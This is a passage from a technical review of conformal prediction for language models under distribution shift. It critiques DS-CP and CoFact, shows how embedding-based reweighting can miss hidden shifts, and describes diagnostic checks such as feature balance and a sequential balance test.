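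DS-CP could easily produce an increase of this size even if similarity contributed nothing. A mass at infinity of 5% moves the threshold from the 90% quantile to roughly the 95% quantile of the weighted calibration scores. Under Lin and colleagues' proposition, a mass of 5% can occur at any effective sample size from 19 to 361, a plausible range for subjects with a few hundred questions. The mass also tends to be larger when the classifier separates the subjects well, because the weights are then more uneven. The sets could therefore grow most for the most distinctive subjects, even if the heavily weighted questions were no closer to the target in difficulty than the others.

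The points near the diagonal are also weaker evidence than they seem. When the target is easier than the source, accurate weights should lower the threshold, which would reduce coverage towards 90% and make the prediction sets smaller. Lin and colleagues report only minimal adjustments for these pairs. The weights may have been too weak to lower the threshold, or the mass at infinity may have cancelled their effect.

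DS-CP applies one threshold to the whole target batch, so for any single pair of subjects, ordinary conformal prediction could produce almost the same sets with a different α. Similarity can help only by setting a higher threshold for pairs with hard targets and a lower one for pairs with easy targets. One could measure this benefit by lowering α for ordinary conformal prediction until its sets were as large on average as those of DS-CP, then comparing how far each method's coverage strayed from 90% across the pairs. Lin and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their main baseline is ordinary conformal prediction at the same α, and they leave broader comparisons to future work.

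A more precise control would randomly shuffle the weights among the calibration questions and recalculate the threshold. This would remove only the link between a question's text and its weight, leaving the sum of the weights, the largest weight, the mass at infinity and the effective sample size unchanged. For each subject pair, the contribution of similarity would be DS-CP's coverage minus the average coverage over many shuffles.

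The general and medical example from the previous section shows how this would work. The target was 80% coverage, and ordinary conformal prediction reached 67% while DS-CP reached 92%. Shuffling the 90 weights leaves the threshold at 0.50 in about 63% of cases and raises it to 0.80 in the rest, so average coverage is about 76%. Roughly 9 of the 25 points gained would therefore remain without any similarity information, and the other 16 come from giving the large weights to the medical questions. This example has only three distinct scores and perfectly accurate weights, so the split on MMLU could be very different.

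If shuffled weights did as well as the real ones on MMLU, a stricter α would be a simpler remedy than embeddings and a classifier. If they did much worse on hard targets, that would be strong evidence for weighting by similarity. Lower thresholds on easy targets would add to that evidence, because a safety margin cannot lower thresholds.

The tests with γ = 0 are the closest to the opposite control because they keep the similarity weights and remove the mass at infinity. Lin and colleagues observe that values of γ below 1 can lead to low coverage, but they do not discuss whether γ = 0 improves on ordinary conformal prediction. A coverage shortfall at γ = 0 would not prove the weights useless, because removing the mass at infinity lowers coverage slightly even when the weights are perfect.

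### Updating the weights as prompts arrive

DS-CP needs a batch of target prompts and assumes that later prompts have the same mix. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) handles prompts that arrive one at a time and whose mix keeps changing. It re-estimates the density ratio at every step without labels for the new prompts. Like Mohri and Hashimoto's method, it returns one answer with doubtful claims removed instead of a set of candidate answers.

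The method describes each prompt and its response by a list of features φ(z) and models the density ratio at step t as

r_t(z) = exp(−φ(z) · θ_t),

where θ_t is a list of coefficients to learn. The difficulty is deciding how much of the past to use. An estimate based on the last few prompts adapts quickly but is noisy, while one based on the last thousand is stable but slow to notice a change.

CoFact avoids a fixed choice by running several estimators, called experts, with lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. About a dozen are enough for 2,000 steps. At each step, the method does the following:

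1. Restart every expert whose lifetime has ended, using the current combined coefficients as its starting point.
2. Average the experts' coefficients to get θ_t, with more weight on experts that have recently performed well.
3. Use the resulting ratios to reweight the calibration set and filter the new response.
4. Update each expert's coefficients with the new prompt and response, then adjust its weight in the average according to how it compared with the combined estimate.

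If the mix of prompts changes suddenly, experts with short lifetimes soon fit the new prompts better and gain influence. Long-lived experts do better in stable periods because they use more data.

The filter uses weighted conformal prediction with the estimated ratios. Unlike DS-CP, it includes the new response's ratio as the weight on an infinite score, so its threshold can vary from one prompt to the next.

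Suppose the calibration set contains five short responses with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and five long ones with scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Each score is the lowest confidence threshold that removes all the false claims from that response. At α = 0.2, the unweighted threshold is 0.7. If long responses make up 80% of new responses, the ratios used as weights are 0.4 for short responses and 1.6 for long ones. For a new long response, the total weight is 11.6 and the threshold rises to 0.8. The filter now deletes a claim with 0.75 confidence that it would have kept before.

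### What the CoFact theorem promises

Hu and colleagues bound the difference between α and the average error rate over T steps, where an error is a filtered response that still contains a false claim. As stated, their theorem gives a bound of the order

max{(V/T)^(2/3), T^(−1/2)} + n^(−1/2),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of calibration responses, and V adds up how much the distribution of prompts and responses changes from each step to the next. However, the proof supports only the exponent 1/3 for V/T. This makes the bound weaker. If the changes add up to 2 over 2,000 steps, V/T is 0.001, so the first term is 0.1 instead of 0.01. With either exponent, the gap shrinks to zero as n and T grow, provided that V grows more slowly than T.

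The theorem assumes covariate shift and a bounded density ratio of the exponential form above. The second assumption can fail if the features omit something that has become more common.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average error rate over the whole period. An error rate of 20% in the first half and zero in the second would meet a 10% target. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may not hold over shorter intervals.

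### Results on simulated shifts

The first tests used two existing collections of responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo. MedLFQA contains long answers to medical questions, and WikiData contains short biographies. Language models split the responses into claims and labeled each claim true or false, so some labels are wrong.

Hu and colleagues divided each collection at random into a calibration half and a test half, then drew 2,000 test prompts with probabilities that changed over time. In MedLFQA, the changes increasingly favoured long responses, which are harder to keep free of errors because each additional claim could be wrong. In WikiData, they favoured people whose Wikipedia pages get few views. The probabilities moved steadily in one direction, followed a sine wave, alternated between two levels or switched at random.

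The next table shows the range of results over these four patterns, with each result averaged over five runs. Factuality is the share of filtered responses without a false claim, and the target is 90%. The group-conditional filter, by Cherian and colleagues, is designed to achieve the target error rate within chosen groups of prompts. The two fixed-ratio filters estimate the density ratio once, one from the first 500 test prompts and the other from all of them.

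| Filter | MedLFQA: factuality | MedLFQA: claims kept | WikiData: factuality | WikiData: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 80.8–82.8% | 91.0–91.2% | 87.5–88.4% | 78.0–78.2% |
| Group-conditional | 93.7–94.9% | 36.4–40.0% | 71.6–72.6% | 90.9–91.0% |
| Fixed ratio, first 500 prompts | 81.9–83.6% | 89.5–90.0% | 87.5–88.5% | 78.0–78.3% |
| Fixed ratio, all prompts | 84.8–85.5% | 85.3–86.1% | 88.7–89.5% | 76.8–77.3% |
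| CoFact | 89.4–90.0% | 71.4–71.8% | 89.5–89.7% | 74.8–74.9% |

CoFact's factuality was the closest to 90% on both collections. On MedLFQA, it roughly halved the error rate but reduced the share of claims kept from 91% to about 72%. A filter that deleted every claim would have a factuality of 100%, so factuality has to be read together with the share of claims kept. On WikiData, the unweighted filter was only about two points below 90%, and a fixed ratio from all the prompts did nearly as well as CoFact under three of the four patterns.

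The fixed ratio's weaker result on MedLFQA may not be due only to its failure to track changes. Hu and colleagues also ran a test in which the target differed from the source but then stayed the same, so there was nothing to track. The fixed ratio could use every test prompt, but it still reached only 85.9%, while CoFact reached 90.4%. The fixed ratio kept 86.2% of the claims and CoFact kept 71.3%.

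Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of CoFact's robustness. It could also arise because CoFact's constantly changing estimates produce more uneven weights and more mass at infinity, which makes the filter stricter. Their tests with smaller calibration sets are consistent with this explanation. Under the steady shift, CoFact had a factuality of 92.0% and kept 61% of the claims with about 240 calibration responses, compared with 89.0% and 72% with about 1,440. A smaller calibration set tends to leave more mass at infinity, so some of CoFact's strictness may have little to do with the density ratio. Shuffling the weights of the calibration responses would help measure how much.

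Hu and colleagues also tested the filter with noisy features, adding random noise at a level of 0.15 to features whose median value was about 0.15. On MedLFQA, factuality fell by only one or two points, and the filter kept 77% to 78% of the claims. This is encouraging for users with imperfect features, but it also suggests that much of the improvement over the unweighted filter did not depend on precise features.

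Adaptive conformal inference is a useful comparison because it uses no similarity information. After each response, it uses a label showing whether the response contained a false claim to make the filter slightly stricter or looser. Under the steady shift on MedLFQA, one setting reached 88.2% factuality with 74.7% of claims kept, and another reached 90.9% with 63.5%. CoFact fell between them, at 89.5% with 71.5%, which is about the same trade-off. Its filter was therefore no better at separating true claims from false ones than a well-tuned threshold without weights. Its advantage was finding a suitable level of strictness without using any labels.

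Hu and colleagues created the shifts in a way that favoured all the methods that estimate a ratio. They chose test prompts using only recorded features, which were page views for WikiData and, for MedLFQA, prompt length, response length, two measures of the response's log-probability and the original data set. Two prompts with the same recorded features kept the same relative frequency throughout, and the truth of each claim never changed, so the key assumption of reweighting held by construction. The selection probabilities also had the same exponential form as the ratios in the theorem. These experiments test how well CoFact estimates and tracks a suitable ratio, but they include no hidden shift and so do not test how it performs under one.

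MedLFQA also differs from the setting DS-CP addresses. Response length and log-probability depend on the model's output, so a sentence embedding of the prompt would capture them only indirectly.

### Real prompts over time

To test a shift they had not designed, Hu and colleagues built WildChat+ from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used a language model to select prompts that could be answered from Wikipedia, retrieved the relevant pages and had the claims in the responses checked against them. Because this was expensive, they annotated only a random sample of 1,450 prompts. They calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half.

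They sorted the prompts into ten topics and found that the topics' shares changed considerably over 40 periods. But with 1,450 prompts, there are only about 36 per period. A topic with a constant 10% share would then vary by about five percentage points from one period to the next by chance, so part of the apparent movement may be noise.

The unweighted and group-conditional filters stayed below the 90% factuality target for most of the test. CoFact also fell short over the first 50 steps, when it had few new prompts to learn from, but came close to the target after about step 150. A new service would therefore have the weakest protection at the start, when the operator knows least about the new prompts.

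This test is the more realistic of the two because its design didn't guarantee that the density ratio would account for the change in reliability. But it is small. Hu and colleagues plotted factuality as a moving average over about 100 responses, so each point has a standard error of about three percentage points when factuality is near 90%. The plot covers only about 350 steps, so it contains few independent windows after CoFact has adapted.

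The labels add further uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, CoFact deletes the claim that Visual Studio Code is "open-source", and Hu and colleagues count that claim as a hallucination. Microsoft publishes most of the editor's source code under an open licence but distributes the finished program under its own terms, so a checker could reasonably mark the claim true or false.

Hu and colleagues compared CoFact with a fixed density ratio only on the simulated shifts. Their results therefore don't show whether the continual updates were necessary on WildChat+, or whether one set of weights from the first few hundred prompts would have worked as well.

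## When similar prompts hide different reliability

In the example with general and medical questions, the DS-CP threshold of 0.80 covered every general question and 90% of the medical ones. Since 80% of the target prompts were medical, coverage in the target was 92%. This calculation assumed that medical questions in the target were like those in the calibration set. Suppose there are two kinds of medical question that the embedding does not distinguish. Some require recalling a fact, such as which drug treats a condition, and others require working out a dose. At the threshold of 0.80, the answer sets cover 95% of recall questions but only 45% of dosage questions.

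In the source, 90% of the medical questions are about recall and 10% are about dosage, so coverage of medical questions is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, as before. In the target, the two kinds are equally common, so coverage of medical questions falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70. Overall coverage is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.76, below the 80% the user asked for.

The weights do not change, because medical questions as a whole are exactly as common as before. Their density ratio remains 2.4, the effective sample size about 45 and the mass at infinity 2.6%, so the user cannot detect the problem from anything DS-CP computes. Lin and colleagues argue that their method becomes more conservative when the source contains little information about the target, but this is true only if the embeddings reflect the difference between the domains.

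Coverage falls by four points for every ten-point rise in the share of dosage questions among the medical prompts. It stays at or above the 80% target until that share exceeds 40%, but only because the threshold happened to give initial coverage 12 points above the target. If coverage had started at exactly 80%, any increase in the share of dosage questions would have pushed it below the target.

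A representation that separated the two kinds of question would fix the problem but reduce the effective sample size. Dosage questions make up 3.3% of the source and 40% of the target, so their density ratio is 12. Suppose the calibration set contains three of them, two of which score 0.95. The DS-CP threshold then rises to 0.95, which admits any option with a probability of at least 0.05. Those three questions account for 35% of the mass, and the effective sample size drops from 45 to about 17.

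Real embeddings would probably separate many dosage calculations from recall questions, because the wording is different. Prompts that differ by only a word or a number are harder to separate.

### Edits that barely move an embedding

Calculating a dose of 2 mg per kilogram for a 60 kg patient is easier than calculating 1.75 mg per kilogram for a 63.5 kg patient, although the two prompts are almost identical as text. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings capture such differences. They built 1,000 financial questions, each with two candidate answers that differ only in a number. For example, for a question about who owns more than 15% of a company, one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other 5%. An embedding model passes if it places the question closer to the answer that meets the condition, so guessing would score 50%.

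The 13 embedding models averaged 54%. Those built on large language models reached 56%, compared with 51% for smaller encoders. The version of MiniLM that Lin and colleagues used by default scored between 49% and 52.5%, depending on how the numbers were written, which is no better than guessing. The highest score was 74%, for a much larger model on numbers such as 0.8.

Negation causes similar trouble. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and added a negated version of one sentence from each pair. When people had rated the pair as dissimilar, the embeddings placed the sentence closer to its negation than to its partner in 99% of cases, which is reasonable because a sentence and its negation share a topic. When people had rated the pair as roughly similar, the negation was closer in 52% of cases.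 For near-paraphrases, the embeddings placed the paraphrase closer than the negation in only 77% of cases. One model gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.94 to its negation and 0.82 to a paraphrase.

These tests measure distance, whereas DS-CP trains a classifier on the individual numbers in each embedding, so it can use information that hardly affects the distance between two texts. Cao improved the handling of negation by giving some embedding dimensions more weight, without retraining the models, so the embeddings carry some information about negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead fine-tunes MPNet, which Lin and colleagues also tried, on examples from a language model. If negated questions are much more common in the target, a domain classifier might detect this even with ordinary embeddings, but local weights would probably miss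 it because they depend directly on distance.

A small edit to a prompt affects coverage only if it changes how reliably the model answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading providers on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

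The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently across repeated runs and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. The drop was far larger for weaker models. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

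Most of the fall from 97% to 86% could come from random errors unrelated to the edits, so it does not prove that some variants are much harder than others. A model that failed a random 3% of its attempts would get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. Such errors do not create a hidden shift, because they are equally likely on every variant. Kelly and colleagues also kept only original questions that at least one of five models had failed in testing, so such failures are more common on the exam than in ordinary use.

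The exam points to a more serious problem for prompts that include images. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The text embedding would be the same whether the picture showed two mugs or twenty. If a service weighted calibration questions by their text alone, the weights would not change when users began to send more cluttered pictures.

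*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports how Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered mathematics problems in their original wording and in seven rewordings with the same meaning. On an easy problem about dividing 64 in the ratio 2:4:6, its answer never changed. On a harder problem with complex numbers, it answered the original correctly but chose the correct option on only two of the seven rewordings. These examples don't establish how often this happens, but they show that the effect of rewording can depend on the question.

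Deng et al. and Cao measured embeddings but not a model's answers, while Kelly et al. measured answers but not embeddings. The claim that small edits cause hidden shifts in coverage is therefore an inference from the two findings combined. It also requires the harder version of a prompt to be more common in the target domain than in the calibration data. If 5% of prompts contain a negation in both domains, the threshold already accounts for them. If the share rises from 5% to 25% in the target and coverage is 20 points lower on negated prompts, overall coverage falls by 0.20 × 0.20, or four points.

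### The same prompts, answered by a different model

If an operator calibrates with one model and deploys another, weights based on prompts cannot correct for the difference, just as they could not for the changed settings in Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests. Suppose each false claim has a 5% chance of passing the filter for doubtful claims. The filter then removes every false claim from an answer that contains two of them 0.95² = 90% of the time. If a weaker model makes six false claims per answer, the same threshold removes them all only 0.95⁶ = 74% of the time.

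In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a mismatch of this kind. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model receives reference text along with the question. Small open models answered mathematics problems, search-engine questions and requests for biographies, and a conformal filter removed claims with low confidence scores. The researchers set the filter's threshold once with 50 examples generated by the model under test and once with 50 examples from Mohri and Hashimoto's work, in which GPT-4 had written the answers.

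With the GPT-4 examples, the share of outputs free of false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was largest in mathematics. When Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, some scoring methods that check each claim against the reference text still met the target, but only by deleting many more true claims. These methods did not perform as well when Chen and colleagues switched to other small models.

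The comparison changes the labeller as well as the model. People labelled the GPT-4 claims and a language model labelled the others, and a stricter or more lenient judge also shifts the threshold. Sample size is another problem. At a 90% target, the true coverage of a threshold based on only 50 examples has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, even without any shift. A drop as large as the one in mathematics is hard to explain by chance, but smaller differences could be noise.

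A second experiment by Chen and colleagues gives cleaner evidence because it changed only the claims in the answers, not the questions. They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with false ones, which a language model had written to resemble the original model's mistakes. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of planted claims grew. It returned to its target when the calibration answers also contained enough planted claims, but the filter then became so strict that it deleted every claim in many more answers.

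Planting false claims is bound to raise the error rate, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about real deployments. But the experiment does show that the threshold has to be set using answers like those it will filter.

### Correct answers that have changed

An operator usually knows when the model has changed, but may not notice when a correct answer has, as in the earlier example of a tax allowance after a new budget. The effect on coverage depends on what is out of date. Suppose the model and the calibration answers are equally old, and coverage would be 90% if no answers had changed. If the answers to 10% of the target questions have changed and the model gives the new answers almost no probability, the sets miss all of them and coverage falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The sets that fail can also be the most misleading. If the model gives the old allowance a high probability, the set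 contains only that figure, which makes the wrong answer look certain.

The reverse happens when the model is up to date but the calibration answers are old, for example after an operator adds a search tool. The model then gives correct answers that count as wrong when compared with the old ones. Their high scores raise the threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger than necessary.

Reweighting by similarity could make the first situation worse. Suppose users of the new service ask mostly about current rules, so the classifier gives more weight to calibration questions about rules. The recorded answers to these questions are the most likely to be out of date, and the questions may also have low scores because the model learned the same outdated facts. In that case, the extra weight lowers the threshold just as the model becomes less reliable.

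Adding the date to each prompt does not solve the problem, because no calibration question has a date from after the answers changed. The dates turn a change in the answers into a change in the prompts, which resembles covariate shift, but the overlap condition fails and the density ratio for the new prompts is infinite. The only remedy is to recheck the recorded answers.

The problem with outdated knowledge follows from the definitions, but it is the least tested of the ways similar prompts can mislead. Lin and colleagues list it among the shifts on which they still want to evaluate DS-CP. Their MMLU experiments used one fixed set of correct answers.

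### Differences in style that do not matter

Similarity can also fail in the opposite direction, when prompts look different but the model answers them equally well. Suppose a company calibrates on 100 customer questions, 90 from formal emails and 10 from a chat window, but 90% of the questions in its new service come through chat. If the model is equally reliable on both, the unweighted threshold would still give the right coverage.

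The density ratio is 9 for chat questions and 0.11 for emails. These ratios are correct, so a better classifier would not help. The weights add up to 100, but the effective sample size is about 12. DS-CP puts 9/109, or 8.3%, of the mass at infinity. At α = 0.1, this moves the threshold from the 91st percentile of the calibration scores to the 98th percentile of the weighted scores. The threshold cannot be lower than the highest score among the ten chat questions, so one question with an unusually high score can enlarge every answer set. At α = 0.05, the mass at infinity exceeds the permitted error rate, and DS-CP returns every possible answer to every customer.

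This error is safer than a hidden shift because coverage tends to be too high. But a set with every option is useless, and the user may wrongly conclude that the model is unreliable in the new domain. Lin and colleagues prove, in their proposition about the mass at infinity, that uneven weights have this effect whether or not the unevenness is related to reliability. They name changes of style, such as paraphrases, as another shift they have yet to test.

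The best measurements of how style and topic attract irrelevant neighbours come from research on routing, the task of choosing which of several language models should answer a prompt. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of prompts, RouterBench and SPROUT, which record how well 11 and 13 models, respectively, answered them. Each collection combines several benchmarks. Torti and colleagues removed one benchmark at a time and looked for the 100 nearest neighbours of its prompts among the rest.

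On average, one other benchmark supplied 78% of these neighbours in RouterBench and 84% in SPROUT, because its prompts were close in topic or format. But its results were rarely the best predictor of which models would do well on the removed prompts. A router that relied on the nearest neighbours did no better than one that always chose the best single model. On RouterBench, they scored 0.6615 and 0.6618 respectively, after a penalty for cost.

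Format can matter to reliability, so stripping it out is not always right. When Torti and colleagues allowed only neighbours with the same answer format, either multiple choice or free-form, the router's score on RouterBench rose from 0.6615 to 0.6974. The gain on SPROUT was much smaller. The restriction also changed which benchmarks could supply neighbours, and part of the benefit may have come from better predictions of cost. A user cannot tell from the prompts alone whether a difference in format signals a change in reliability.

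### How well embeddings predict errors

For reweighting to work, the model should answer calibration questions about as reliably as the target prompts they resemble. One way to test this is to predict from a question's text whether a model will answer it correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports such a test on kinds of task that were not in the predictors' training data. It scores the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly above a randomly chosen one it answered incorrectly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

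A predictor based on GloVe, an older method of embedding words, reached 0.74, and one based on a LLaMA language model reached 0.79. A predictor that used ratings of what each question demanded of the model reached 0.81. The text of a question therefore contains information about whether a model will answer it correctly. The two text-based predictors did much worse in a harder test that withheld whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. That test is closer to what happens when a service enters a new field.

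GloVe is cruder than the sentence embeddings that people now use for reweighting, but Torti and colleagues found a similar pattern with a modern embedding model. When neighbours could come from any benchmark, about 95% of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in RouterBench came from the prompt's own benchmark, and 97% in SPROUT. Within a benchmark, prompts on the same subject also tended to be close together. Torti and colleagues measured a prompt's difficulty by the share of models that answered it well. Neighbours on the same subject were closer in difficulty than randomly chosen prompts on that subject, but the difference was small in RouterBench and larger in SPROUT.

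An embedding with these properties would easily distinguish medical questions from general ones, but it would be much less reliable at distinguishing easy medical questions from hard ones, which the example at the start of this section required.

The prompt contains some of the missing information, but the sentence embedding doesn't capture it. Torti and colleagues predicted each model's success on prompts from a held-out benchmark by averaging its results on the 100 nearest neighbours. Finding those neighbours with a language model's internal states instead of a sentence embedding reduced the squared error by 14% on RouterBench and 22% on SPROUT.

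Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks to see whether more elaborate methods could extract finer information from the same embeddings. Simple nearest-neighbour averaging was one of the two best methods on every benchmark, and the leading methods differed by fractions of a percentage point. All of them fell 10 to 30 points short of an ideal router, which picks a correct model whenever there is one. The failures were concentrated on hard prompts, which few models answered correctly. Relative to the ideal router, the routers chose a wrong model 5 to 12 times as often on these prompts as on easier ones.

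A lack of training data does not explain most of the shortfall. Lu and colleagues increased the number of training prompts from about 23,000 to 302,000, used a larger embedding model, and trained it for routing. Together, these changes raised accuracy by only 1.24 percentage points on average, leaving it 13 points below the ideal. They conclude that the methods mostly learn which models are good overall, and that further progress may require examining the start of a model's answer.

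Routing is harder than calibration in one respect, because a router has to identify the prompts on which the usual best model fails and another succeeds, while a conformal method only needs an estimate of how reliable one model is on different kinds of prompt. If two models tend to fail on the same questions, an embedding could predict very well which questions those are and still be useless for choosing between the models. The routing results therefore suggest that embeddings may miss fine distinctions between prompts, but they do not measure how much coverage a reweighted threshold would lose.

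### When topic is a good guide

The same studies also support using text similarity. Nearest-neighbour methods match far more complex ones because topic and task already explain much of the difference in performance. In *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025), the performance score with one embedding model and 100 neighbours ranged from 62 on programming tasks to 91 on school science questions. Replacing BERT with a newer embedding model raised the average score over six benchmarks only from 77.2 to 77.7.

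If a service gets more programming tasks and fewer science questions, an embedding will detect the change, and the change matters for reliability. Zhou and Cheng's weighting by subject worked on TriviaQA because the shift was of this type, so the method didn't need to make fine distinctions between questions.

Averages over whole tasks can help even with a task missing from the source. Torti and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how much a new prompt resembled each known benchmark, then weighted each model's average results on those benchmarks by these estimates. With the same sentence embedding, this router scored 0.7006 on RouterBench, compared with 0.6615 for nearest neighbours, and 0.7603 on SPROUT, compared with 0.7529. Broad groups seem to transfer better than the closest individual prompts, which supports weighting by domain rather than by distance to each prompt. However,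 the scores include cost, and when only correct answers counted, no router beat the best single model on a removed benchmark.

The strong influence of topic on embeddings may also explain why Lin and colleagues obtained similar coverage with MiniLM, MPNet and E5. Lu and colleagues likewise found that routing accuracy hardly depended on which of six embedding models, including MiniLM and MPNet, they used. If all embeddings encode topic well and difficulty poorly, swapping them will change little. Agreement between embeddings is then weak evidence that the weights are right, because all the embeddings can miss the same hidden shift.

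Topic is least helpful when the target's subject is missing from the source, as in Lin and colleagues' test. Torti and colleagues' results suggest that the calibration questions most similar to those in a new subject often poorly predict performance on it. The problem may be milder between MMLU subjects, which differ less than separate benchmarks do. But the finding adds to the suspicion that some of DS-CP's improvement on MMLU came from its safety margin and not from similarity weighting.

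Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, call prompt similarity and shared words "often only shallow proxies" for what makes a model reliable. They give this as a reason to build nonconformity scores from the model's internal layers, and their experiments compare those scores with scores based on the model's output. They do not compare good and bad calibration weights, so even if their scores performed clearly better, that would not show that weighting by similarity fails. The routing studies do support their claim about similarity for differences in difficulty within a subject and for unfamiliar kinds of task. When only the mix of familiar subjects changes, however, similarity captures much of what matters.

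## Checking a reweighted threshold before relying on it

As the example with recall and dosage questions showed, a reweighted threshold can miss its coverage target even when the effective sample size and the mass at infinity look normal. Other checks catch some of these failures. It is best to start with the easiest checks, which use only the weights, then move to those that use unlabelled target prompts, and finally to those that need correct answers.

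### Checks on the weights and the overlap

The effective sample size and the mass at infinity show whether a few questions dominate the threshold. If the mass at infinity exceeds α, every set contains every option, and the user can skip further checks.

Lou and Luo predicted household wealth from satellite images in countries missing from the calibration data. They kept a split of the data only if the domain classifier's AUROC was at most 0.95 and the effective sample size was at least 5% of the calibration set. Only 747 of 2,600 splits passed. Even among those, a standard weighted rule exceeded the permitted 10% error rate 18.7% of the time. This screen also cannot detect weights that are too even, such as those that kept the effective sample size near 80% in the Fashion-MNIST experiment.

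The next check is whether each target prompt has a close counterpart in the calibration set. To set a cutoff for "close", the user can measure the distance from each calibration question to its nearest neighbour among the others and take the 95th percentile. Without a shift, about 5% of target prompts would be farther than this from every calibration question. If 30% are, the calibration set probably lacks some kinds of prompt. This check can detect a failure that doesn't show up in the weights. In the earlier example with ten calibration questions and none about drug interactions, the weights were all equal, but half of the target prompts had no counterpart.

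The user can then recompute the threshold with other embedding models. If reweighting were valid with each of them, the thresholds would differ only because of sampling and estimation error. A threshold of 0.65 with MiniLM and 0.90 with E5 suggests that at least one is unreliable, but doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence that the thresholds are reliable, as the previous section explained. The user can also compare the threshold with those from shuffled weights to see whether the text of the prompts affects it.

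### Balancing features that affect reliability

Good weights make the source resemble the target in every respect that affects the model's reliability. The user can test this by choosing some features and comparing their weighted averages in the source with their averages in the target. In the example with recall and dosage questions, the result would be:

| Feature | Source | Weighted source | Target |
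|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | 33% | 80% | 80% |
| Question about a dose | 3% | 8% | 40% |

After weighting, the calibration data matches the target data exactly by subject, but the share of dosage questions still differs by 32 percentage points. The user will find this gap only if they think to count those questions. Sensible features to check first are prompt length, question type, and whether the prompt contains a calculation, a negation or a date.

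The model's confidence, such as the probability of its top option, is especially useful to compare because it can reveal a difference that nobody thought to list. If confidence is lower on questions about doses than on questions about facts, average confidence will be lower on the target than on the weighted source. The comparison misses the difference if the model is equally confident on both kinds of question but wrong more often about doses.

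An imbalance does not always affect the scores much. In a simulation by Pournaderi, the population produced by one set of estimated weights differed from the target by 19 percentage points in total variation distance. The distribution of scores was off by only 0.3 points, because most of the error was in features unrelated to the scores.

The ideal feature to balance would be the probability that the correct answer to a given prompt scores at or below the threshold. Under covariate shift, the difference in this feature's average between the reweighted calibration data and the target data equals the coverage error that remains after reweighting. A user can estimate this probability by training a predictor on labelled source questions outside the calibration set, but the predictor's errors make the check less reliable.

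### A sequential test of balance

With few prompts, two averages can look close by chance. An operator who recomputes the gap between them every day until it looks small will also tend to stop on a day when it is small by chance. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (Choi, 2026) proposes a test that accounts for both problems.

The null hypothesis is that the weights are inadequate, meaning that for at least one feature on a list, the target average differs from the weighted source average by more than a chosen tolerance. A small sample therefore makes the test harder to pass. An ordinary test for a difference starts by assuming the averages are equal, so weights can pass it just because the sample is small.

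The test tracks each feature's average over the target prompts seen so far and puts an interval around it. The weights pass once every interval fits inside its tolerance band, which runs from the weighted source average minus the tolerance to that average plus the tolerance. For J features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, one valid choice extends the interval after N prompts by

√( ln(2Jπ²N² / (6δ)) / (2N) )

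on either side of the running average. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals then contain the true target averages at every step. If a true average lies outside its band, no interval containing it can fit inside the band. Inadequate weights therefore have a chance of at most δ of ever passing, however often the operator looks.

With three features, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of five percentage points, this protection requires about 4,400 prompts under the formula, even if the averages match exactly. A tolerance of ten points requires about 950. The operator must fix the weights, features and tolerances before the test begins, so the batch that trained the domain classifier cannot also serve as the test data.

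The weighted source averages are usually estimates too, and the test allows for this by narrowing the bands. Suppose the source average lies somewhere between 0.40 and 0.46 and the tolerance is 0.05. The target interval must then fit between 0.41 and 0.45 to be within 0.05 of every plausible source average. If the source interval is wider than twice the tolerance, the weights cannot pass. Adding source prompts without known answers can help narrow the source interval, because the balance check does not use answers.

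Choi tested the method on simulated, normally distributed data, with up to 1,200 target inputs and δ = 0.05:

| Weights | Features checked | Tolerance | Share of runs that passed | Median inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 0.25 | 90.8% | 912 |
| Correct for half the shift | 5 | 0.20 | 0% | – |
| Correct for 5 of 20 features | the same 5 | 0.30 | 100% | 632 |
| Correct for 5 of 20 features | all 20 | 0.30 | 0% | – |

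The last two rows use the same weights, so the result depends entirely on which features the operator lists. Choi also describes a monitor that multiplies the density ratios of successive inputs and doesn't require a list of features. It tests whether the weights are better than no weights, which is a much easier test to pass. Weights that corrected half the shift typically passed after six inputs.

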